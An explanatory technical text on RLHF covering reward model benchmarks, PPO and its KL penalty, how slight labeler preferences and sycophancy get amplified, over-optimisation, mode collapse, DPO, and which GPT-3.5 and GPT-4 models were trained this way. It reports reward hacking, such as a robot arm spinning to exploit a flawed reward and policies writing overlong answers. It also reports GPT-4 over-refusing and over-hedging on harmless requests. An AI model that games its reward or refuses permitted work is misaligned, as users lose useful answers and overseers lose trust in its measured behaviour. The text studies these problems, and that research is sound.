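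The clearest experiment on label noise uses simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons of a robot arm reaching for a target. The model predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly, but an arm trained on its scores reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun because fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the training data. When the researchers added different kinds of noise to the labels, accuracy on new comparisons stayed high but the resulting behaviour got much worse.

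Random errors in the labels do less harm when there is enough data, because they average out over many comparisons. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend predicted by the theory still appeared after noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, although noisy labels probably require more comparisons. Collecting more comparisons does not remove a consistent lean towards lists or technical vocabulary.

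### Checking a reward model before using it

The usual first check is accuracy on held-out comparisons, preferably from prompts and labelers that the reward model has not seen. Low accuracy is a good reason to stop, but high accuracy is weaker evidence that the reward model is good. Held-out comparisons usually contain the same accidental patterns as the training data, so this check would not have caught the spinning arm.

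Researchers can also test reward models on public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. On most prompts, a reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1%, but scored 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

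Such a score is a good predictor of results in best-of-N sampling, where a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, but only a rough guide for PPO. In best-of-N sampling, the correlation between score and performance across 113 reward models was 0.87. In PPO, low-scoring reward models gave poor results, but decent and good ones gave about the same results. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

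RewardBench 2 tests reward models in six areas, none of which is reading difficulty. One area, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks that the reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than between one right answer and another. A team could usefully copy this design with correct explanations at several reading levels.

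RM-Bench tests the effect of style more directly. In its easy part, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard part, the wrong answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports one reward model that scored 87.6% on the easy part and 42.0% on the hard part, where guessing would give 50%. Correcting for several surface features narrowed the gap, to 74.0% and 54.3%. Correcting for length alone reversed it, to 46.3% and 72.0%. Most of these differences would disappear in an average over the parts.

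The most informative way to check how a reward model scores a particular feature is to use matched pairs, two answers to the same prompt that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a language model first rewrites an answer to add the feature, such as technical jargon, and then rewrites the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any general effect of machine rewriting is present in both. The researchers recorded how often the reward model scored the jargon version higher, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs.

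Human judgements are needed for comparison because a reward model that favours a feature is not necessarily wrong. The reward models tested strongly favoured answers in list form, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon they disagreed more than half the time. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it only 54.4% of the time. Averaged over five features, the correlation between a feature and the reward model's choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. Reinforcement learning against these reward models could therefore make vocabulary harder than readers want. The judges were experienced online workers fluent in English, so less confident readers might object to jargon even more.

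A hundred pairs is enough to find a large bias but not a small one. If a reward model scores the jargon version higher in 60 of 100 pairs, the standard error is about five points, and the result is only just distinguishable from chance. The test should also account for length, since replacing a technical term with an explanation usually adds words. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which is about social stereotypes, estimates how the length difference affects the choice and reports the preference that would remain at equal length.

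Tests with matched pairs have found problems in reward models that do well on benchmarks. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. An older model in the test favoured wordy answers. The developers of several newer ones had tried to remove that bias, and those models penalised wordiness enough to prefer some short wrong answers to long correct ones. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT's reward model favoured hedged answers, but OpenAI has not released it, so outsiders can't run the same tests on it.

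*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) provides two further checks. The first is to train two reward models on separate halves of the data, use one to choose the best of many answers, and score the chosen answers with the other. For ordinary reward models, the gap between the two scores grew with the number of candidates, a sign that the first model's choices partly reflected quirks of its own half. This check can't reveal a bias that both halves share. The second is to fit a simpler model whose workings are visible. Go and colleagues had a language model rate each answer on 13 named qualities, including readability, ease of understanding and excessive length, then used logistic regression to find how much each quality counted towards people's choices. The weights are easy to interpret, but they depend on the language model's ratings of qualities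 such as readability.

Correcting one bias in a reward model can strengthen another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), corrections for length are most likely to strengthen the biases toward flattery and expressed confidence. After a correction, a team should rerun the matched pairs for every feature it cares about, including those that showed no bias the first time.

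## Optimising the chat model against the reward

In the last stage of InstructGPT's training, the policy wrote about 256,000 answers to 31,144 customer prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. After each batch, the PPO algorithm, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, slightly changed the probabilities of the tokens in those answers.

### One PPO update

This example uses the moon landing prompt again, with invented scores. The policy writes an answer of 20 tokens, picking each one at random according to its current probabilities. The randomness matters because training can only reinforce wording that the policy sometimes produces. The reward model gives the finished answer a score of 1.9.

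The program then works out the KL penalty. For each token, it divides the probability the policy gave by the probability the SFT model would have given and takes the natural logarithm, then adds up the results. If the policy made each of the 20 tokens 1.35 times as likely as the SFT model did, each logarithm would be 0.30 and the sum would be 6.0. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied this sum by 0.02, which here gives a penalty of 0.12 and leaves a reward of 1.78. The average of the sum over everything the policy might write is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This average is never negative, although the sum for a single answer can be.

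Whether 1.78 is good depends on the prompt. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward from each point in the answer onwards. OpenAI started it as a copy of the reward model. If it expected 1.1 at the outset, the answer did 0.68 better than expected. This difference is called the advantage, and each token gets its own, because the prediction changes as the answer unfolds. PPO then adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the following quantity, averaged over tokens:

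min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

Here A is the token's advantage, and ρ is its new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising the probability to 0.36 increases the quantity, but raising it further does not. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the quantity only until it reaches 0.24. Clipping removes the incentive for a larger change, but one can still happen because an update for one answer also shifts the probabilities in others.

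In each round, OpenAI sampled 512 answers, split them into eight groups of 64 and made one update per group. The whole run took about 500 rounds, or 4,000 updates. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within a round but not across rounds, so hundreds of small changes in the same direction can add up to a very different style. The KL penalty is meant to limit this drift.

### The full objective

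The quantity that InstructGPT's training tried to maximise also has a term for ordinary text:

objective(φ) = E₍x,y₎[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_z[ log π_φ(z) ]

- φ stands for the policy's parameters, which are the only thing that changes.
- x is a customer's prompt and y is an answer the policy wrote to it. The first E is the average over these pairs.
- r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score, with its parameters θ now fixed.
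- π_φ(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to the whole answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started.
- β sets the strength of the KL penalty. OpenAI used 0.02.
- z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text, and the second E is the average over such passages.
- γ sets how much the pretraining text counts. OpenAI used 27.8.

The last term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because models trained without it got worse on public benchmarks. Training used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote. Ouyang and colleagues call the version without this term (γ = 0) "PPO" and the full version "PPO-ptx". The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx.

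### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Without the pretraining term, the best possible policy has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as:

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_SFT) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective for any policy π gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

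The exponential has a large effect on style. Suppose labelers choose answers with some feature, such as a bulleted list, 52% of the time when everything else is equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an accurate reward model would give the feature an advantage of log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. The formula then multiplies the odds of the feature appearing by exp(0.08/β). At β = 0.05 this factor is about 5, and at β = 0.02 it is about 55. If 10% of the SFT model's answers had the feature, the best possible policy would use it this often:

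| Labelers choose the feature | Reward advantage | Share of answers at β = 0.05 | Share of answers at β = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 20% | 45% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 36% | 86% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 86% | over 99.9% |

A preference that no labeler would notice in themselves can therefore decide how most answers look. A chance imbalance in the comparisons can have the same effect. If 600 comparisons pit an answer with a feature against one without it, and labelers don't care about the feature, one side will still win at least 52% of the comparisons about a third of the time. The reward model may learn that imbalance, and the optimisation would amplify it as it would a real preference.

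GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to show how extreme this effect can be. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They also derive the β at which a better-scoring but rarer answer becomes as likely as a more common one. For the 52% feature above, that β is 0.08/log 9, or about 0.036, and most answers would have the feature only once the penalty was weaker than that.

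The example assumes that answers with and without the feature are otherwise equally good. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version without that assumption. They study flattering agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the result holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the feature's original share, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without it. These averages depend heavily on the top scores, so a feature can spread because a few answers with it score exceptionally well, even if answers with it score worse on average. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the increase small for a feature that the SFT model almost never produces. Starting from one answer in a thousand, the 52% feature would reach only about 5% at β = 0.02. The demonstrations help determine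 which styles the policy produces at all, so they matter even for traits that labelers' rankings favour.

These percentages come from a formula that PPO only approximates, when training runs nearly to convergence and the network is flexible enough, as Shapira and colleagues note. InstructGPT's run had a fixed length, and its pretraining term pulled the policy in another direction. The percentages therefore indicate the direction and possible size of the change, but predictions about a real model require measurement.

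### What the training achieved

Ouyang and colleagues tested the finished models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The largest InstructGPT model beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time (±4 points). The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model also beat the largest GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

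All these comparisons are with GPT-3, so they combine the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, and labelers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time. OpenAI had picked that SFT model by its reward model score, so the rankings probably contributed more than this comparison shows.

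Optimising against the reward lowered scores on public benchmarks. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD 2.0 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
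| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and raised HellaSwag above its original score, but recovered little of the loss on DROP. Most of the DROP loss had already happened in SFT, so reinforcement learning can't be the main cause. Part of the loss may also come from the style of the answers. The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer in a full sentence scores lower than the bare phrase. Ouyang and colleagues did not separate this effect from a real loss of ability.

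A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining text. Tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model used GPT-3 itself as the reference and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The scores still did not recover, and the reward fell greatly. Setting γ to 20 or more did restore the scores. Labelers' quality ratings hardly changed with the exact value of γ, so OpenAI could choose it for the benchmarks without making the answers noticeably worse.

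### Over-optimisation

The reward model's score normally keeps rising as training continues, but at some point people stop agreeing that the answers are getting better. Finding that point with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the labellers. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and kept a tenth for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

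The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-N sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy model and differ between the two methods. A larger b makes the curve bend down sooner. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and it returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

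Larger proxy models had a smaller b. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also notes. A larger policy started with a better score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

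The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, which ending the run earlier would also do, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and they ran their other experiments without a KL penalty. Still, a penalty of 0.02 or 0.05 may not make a long run safe.

Gao and colleagues use length to explain the fall. If longer answers are always better in its training examples, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in those examples, where the rule no longer holds. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, the researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. The same could happen with technical vocabulary if the policy comes to use far more specialist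 terms than the SFT model's answers did.

The gold model stands in for people, with whatever biases it learned from OpenAI's labelers. If it overrates long or complex answers, the experiment would count added length or complexity as an improvement. Real over-optimisation for style could therefore start earlier than these curves suggest.

One practical defence against over-optimisation is to save the policy at intervals and have people compare the saved versions without knowing which is which. Another is to collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, where b is a coefficient fitted to their experiments.

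### Loss of variety

When each answers the same request 16 times, an SFT model will usually give more varied answers than a model trained with RLHF. The RLHF objective itself encourages this loss of variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward alone makes the distribution of outputs collapse, since always giving the best-scoring answer earns the highest average reward. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises.

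Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how RLHF changes the variety of a model's summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT and then PPO (β = 0.05), and collected 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The PPO model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Picking the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the use of a reward model can't fully explain that change.

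When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty to restore variety, the model's summaries of each post became even more alike. The formula for the ideal policy predicts the opposite, because a very strong penalty should leave the SFT model and its variety unchanged. This suggests that PPO's path through training matters as well as the objective. The researchers found no meaningful loss of variety in their models trained to follow general instructions, but they suspect their measures don't work well on long answers.

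Newer evidence shows that SFT can reduce the variety of outputs just as much, or more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, through every stage of its training. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

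| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's SFT data came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, which may explain why Think lost so much variety at once. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model. Versions that skipped SFT and DPO kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. None of these models had PPO against a learned reward, so the results don't measure how much variety that step would have removed. They do show that comparing a base model with a chat model isn't enough to establish that RLHF caused the loss.

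Across Olmo 3's training stages, variety of wording mostly held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. On a story-writing task, the final models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 of them were equivalent to about 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9. More answers to the same prompt therefore add little information about a chat model's style, so it is better to measure style across many different prompts.

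### Alternatives to PPO

Best-of-N sampling needs no training beyond the reward model. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 1.8 for N = 16. This small divergence limits how far it can change style. If 10% of answers had headings and the reward model always scored those above the rest, the best of 16 would have headings 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If the reward model only slightly preferred headings, the increase would be far smaller. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, best-of-16 did better than PPO on summaries but worse on general instructions. Each request requires generating 16 answers, so the method is better suited to testing a reward model than to serving millions of users.

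DPO uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the unknown Z(x) cancels out and leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)] )

As in the reward model's loss, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, with β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers y_w is then 53%, and the loss is 0.63. Further training lowers the loss by increasing the difference.

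DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute because the policy generates no answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did as well as PPO or better on sentiment control, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But DPO has the same optimal policy, so it also amplifies slight preferences. It over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

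When a language model replaces the labelers, it compares answers according to written guidelines, and its choices can be used to train a reward model or to train the chat model directly with DPO. People then influence training mainly through the guidelines, and the chat model learns the judging model's stylistic preferences, such as GPT-5.1's preference for longer and more formal answers.

Checkable rewards don't need a judge of any kind. A program gives 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, or for code that passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, the ideal policy keeps answers that earn the same reward in the same proportions as before. If 10% of the correct answers used headings, 10% still would. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, so the style can drift. In practice, the checkable-reward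 stage of Olmo 3 Instruct removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's on a set of school mathematics problems. Checkable rewards also don't directly teach a model to write a clear explanation or a good story. The Olmo 3 versions trained only on these rewards won only about half of their story comparisons with the base model.

Olmo 3's developers combined these methods. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think version was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions, then DPO on some 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The last stage used checkable rewards, no KL penalty and a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and so needs no value function. The Instruct version's SFT data included text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and its DPO data included pairs judged by a GPT model. Olmo 3 could therefore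 have picked up stylistic habits from OpenAI's models by imitation, without being trained with PPO itself.

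## Checking which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models were trained this way

GPT-3.5 is a family of models, and OpenAI did not train all of them with RLHF. One is a base model, another had only SFT, and the others had reinforcement learning. Readers can learn little about RLHF from a study that compares "GPT-3.5" text with human writing unless they can find out which model produced the text. The best evidence of how a model was trained is OpenAI's description of that exact model. The model's behavior is much weaker evidence, and it misled many careful people in 2022.

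### The GPT-3.5 family

In late 2022 OpenAI published a "Model index for researchers", listing the training method of each model in its API. OpenAI has since removed the page, but an archived copy survives. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces two of the index's entries, and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the index to draw the family tree below.

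| Model | Built on | Training after pretraining | RLHF? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code-davinci-002 | Unspecified GPT-3 descendant | None (base model) | No |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | SFT on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated 7/7 (FeedME) | No |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model trained on comparisons | Yes |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | A GPT-3.5 model | SFT on conversations, then PPO | Yes |
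| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003, according to Ye and colleagues | "Optimized for chat" | Yes, as the API version of ChatGPT's model |

OpenAI built code-davinci-002 to write programs, and its pretraining data included billions of lines of source code as well as ordinary text. The documentation does not describe how its pretraining differed from GPT-3's. The original GPT-3, called davinci in the API, is the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of human feedback on text-davinci-003, because the two models also differ in pretraining.

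FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", uses human judgement without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Labelers rate outputs for overall quality, OpenAI keeps those with the top score, and the model learns to imitate them along with the demonstrations. The ratings probably came from the 1-to-7 scores that InstructGPT's labelers gave before ranking, since OpenAI said it had used the same human feedback data.

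This filtering can still change a model's style, though less sharply than reinforcement learning can. Suppose 10% of the candidate answers contain a bulleted list, and labelers give the top score to 30% of the answers with a list and 20% of those without. Lists then appear in 14% of the answers the model imitates. One round of filtering has multiplied the odds of a list by 1.5, whereas under the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, a much weaker preference can multiply them by 50.

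The evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo was trained with RLHF is less direct than for text-davinci-003. On its *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page, OpenAI says only that the models "have been optimized for chat". But OpenAI described using RLHF in its launch post for ChatGPT, and in March 2023 it released gpt-3.5-turbo to developers as the model behind ChatGPT, so it is safe to call gpt-3.5-turbo an RLHF model. Chat training may not be the only difference between it and text-davinci-003. Ye and colleagues suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo may also be smaller, which could explain why it did worse on a few tasks, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

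OpenAI's davinci-002 is easy to confuse with code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI released it in August 2023 to replace the GPT-3 base models, and its *davinci-002* page describes it as a base model without training in following instructions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses it as the "before" model for that reason, and also because newer base models such as Llama may have learned from other chatbots' text. But OpenAI has never identified davinci-002 as the base of gpt-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, so the comparison shows how a base model and some chat models differ and does not isolate the effect of the chat training.

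Conversely, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct can be mistaken for a base model because it continues text as one does, with no chat format or system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation). *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* classes it as a model that had RLHF. OpenAI recommended it as the replacement for code-davinci-002, so anyone who followed that advice mid-study switched from a base model to a tuned one.

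Older studies need extra care because the name "GPT-3.5" did not become public until the model index appeared. Before then, people called text-davinci-002 "GPT-3", and some continued to do so. For a study that gives no exact model name, the date at which its authors collected the text narrows the possibilities:

- Before late November 2022, the best instruction-following model in the API was text-davinci-002, which had SFT only.
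- From then until the end of February 2023, "GPT-3.5" usually means text-davinci-003 or the ChatGPT website. Both had RLHF, but text-davinci-002 was still available too.
- From March 2023, it usually means some version of gpt-3.5-turbo.

### How text-davinci-002 passed for an RLHF model

In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher called Janus published a post about text-davinci-002 on the forum LessWrong, titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse means that a model keeps giving nearly the same output when many different ones would be reasonable.

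When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, and it gave most of the tokens in this reply a probability above 99%. Janus then rewrote part of the second sentence and let the model continue from there, and it produced the same last sentence word for word, leaving the matter up to the individual. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42. Across various prompts, text-davinci-002 gave the most likely number a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, compared with about 1% in a fair draw.

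One suggestion was that the model behaved as if someone had lowered its temperature, the setting that controls how often a program picks less likely tokens. Janus tested this by raising the temperature. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent, though they still began by heading towards the same conclusion.

Several people told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for this model. RLHF had been a plausible explanation because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, and none of the dozens of people Janus had discussed the behavior with over several months had questioned it. Janus put a correction at the top of the post, shortened its title to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, and wrote a second post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, to publicize the correction.

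The mistake came from the way OpenAI announced InstructGPT. In its January 2022 post, OpenAI described training with demonstrations and rankings and introduced the resulting models as the new default in the API. In a side note, it added that the API models were "updated versions" trained with a "similar but slightly different" method, and promised to describe that method later. OpenAI later identified it in the model index as FeedME.

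Janus's observations still hold, but they are now evidence about SFT. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002 collapsed more than RLHF models did, and that RLHF models sometimes gave more varied outputs than base models. But other users who read samples thought text-davinci-003 was more repetitive than text-davinci-002.

RLHF may also have played an indirect part. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, said that the outputs rated 7/7 came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models, but if some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits by imitation. Janus's main comparison was also with davinci, which is not the model text-davinci-002 started from. On a prompt that imitated a Python interpreter,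 text-davinci-002 chose numbers more evenly than davinci, and code-davinci-002 chose them more evenly still.

The confusion continued after the correction. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) describes InstructGPT as trained with RLHF and lists both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as versions of it. Ye and colleagues also call text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, although they correctly give its method as FeedME. The label "InstructGPT" alone therefore doesn't show that a model was trained with reinforcement learning.

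Test scores are no better as a guide to how a model was trained. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) tested OpenAI's models on the same benchmarks and found that text-davinci-003 did about as well as code-davinci-002, its base model, or slightly worse on most of them. The exception was coding. On one test, code-davinci-002 solved 24.2% of the problems at the first attempt, text-davinci-002 solved 29.3% and text-davinci-003 solved 57.6%. This jump may not be due to PPO, because OpenAI warned in the index that models with the same training method might have had different data. The same warning applies to comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 to find out how RLHF affected readability.

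### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 was trained with RLHF but gives almost no details. OpenAI withheld the model's size, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. The credits list people who led work on the reward model, human data collection and synthetic data, which suggests a process broadly like InstructGPT's. They don't show how many comparisons OpenAI collected, what instructions the labelers had or how strong the KL penalty was. The system card, a part of the report about the model's risks, names the reinforcement learning algorithm as PPO.

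OpenAI published several measurements. In the best known, labelers preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and the API. For each prompt, the labelers saw one answer from each model, in random order and without knowing which model had written which, and judged which was closer to what the user would have wanted. OpenAI had removed sensitive, very short and very common prompts. With this many prompts, the margin of error is about one percentage point.

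Both models had RLHF and their pretraining differed, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for RLHF. OpenAI also didn't report the length or format of the answers, so we can't tell whether labelers preferred GPT-4's answers for their content or their presentation.

The exam results come closer to testing RLHF, because OpenAI gave the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining, which agrees with its earlier suggestion that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocked" what GPT-3 could already do. But a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the result doesn't show how clearly either model explains things. OpenAI noted that written answers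 were hard to compare fairly because its method of obtaining them favored a model that follows instructions.

On TruthfulQA, a test in which some of the wrong options are common sayings or misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at picking the true statement. The model was much better after RLHF post-training, but OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions.

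### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of the answers it gives an 80% probability, about 80% should be correct. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, by comparing the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D with how often that letter was right. The base model was very well calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

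OpenAI did not explain the change, but the formula for the ideal RLHF policy suggests one way it could happen. Pretraining rewards a model for accurate probabilities, so if similar questions have the answer A 70% of the time, the model does best by giving A a probability of 70%. RLHF instead rewards the model for the answer it gives. Suppose the reward model scores A 0.04 higher than B, the only other plausible option. With InstructGPT's KL penalty of 0.02, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of A by exp(0.04/0.02), or about 7.4. This would raise A's probability from 70% to about 95%, even though A would still be right only 70% of the time.

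The measurement compares GPT-4 before and after all of its post-training, which included SFT, so reinforcement learning may not be responsible for the whole loss. It also covers the probabilities the model assigns, not the wording of its answers. A model can write "it is difficult to say" while giving each of those words a probability near 100%, much as text-davinci-002 did when asked whether bugs are real. Researchers therefore have to examine the text to learn whether RLHF made a model sound more or less certain.

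### Rewards from a written rubric

Some of the feedback in GPT-4's reinforcement learning came from GPT-4 itself. OpenAI had found that, even after RLHF, its models sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests or hedged too much. According to OpenAI, this can happen when the instructions to labelers are not specific enough.

To correct it, OpenAI used what it calls rule-based reward models. Each of these is GPT-4 working as a classifier, with no training examples for the task. It receives the policy's answer, usually the prompt, and a rubric written by a person in the form of a multiple-choice question. One such rubric sorts answers into four classes:

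- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer with disallowed content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

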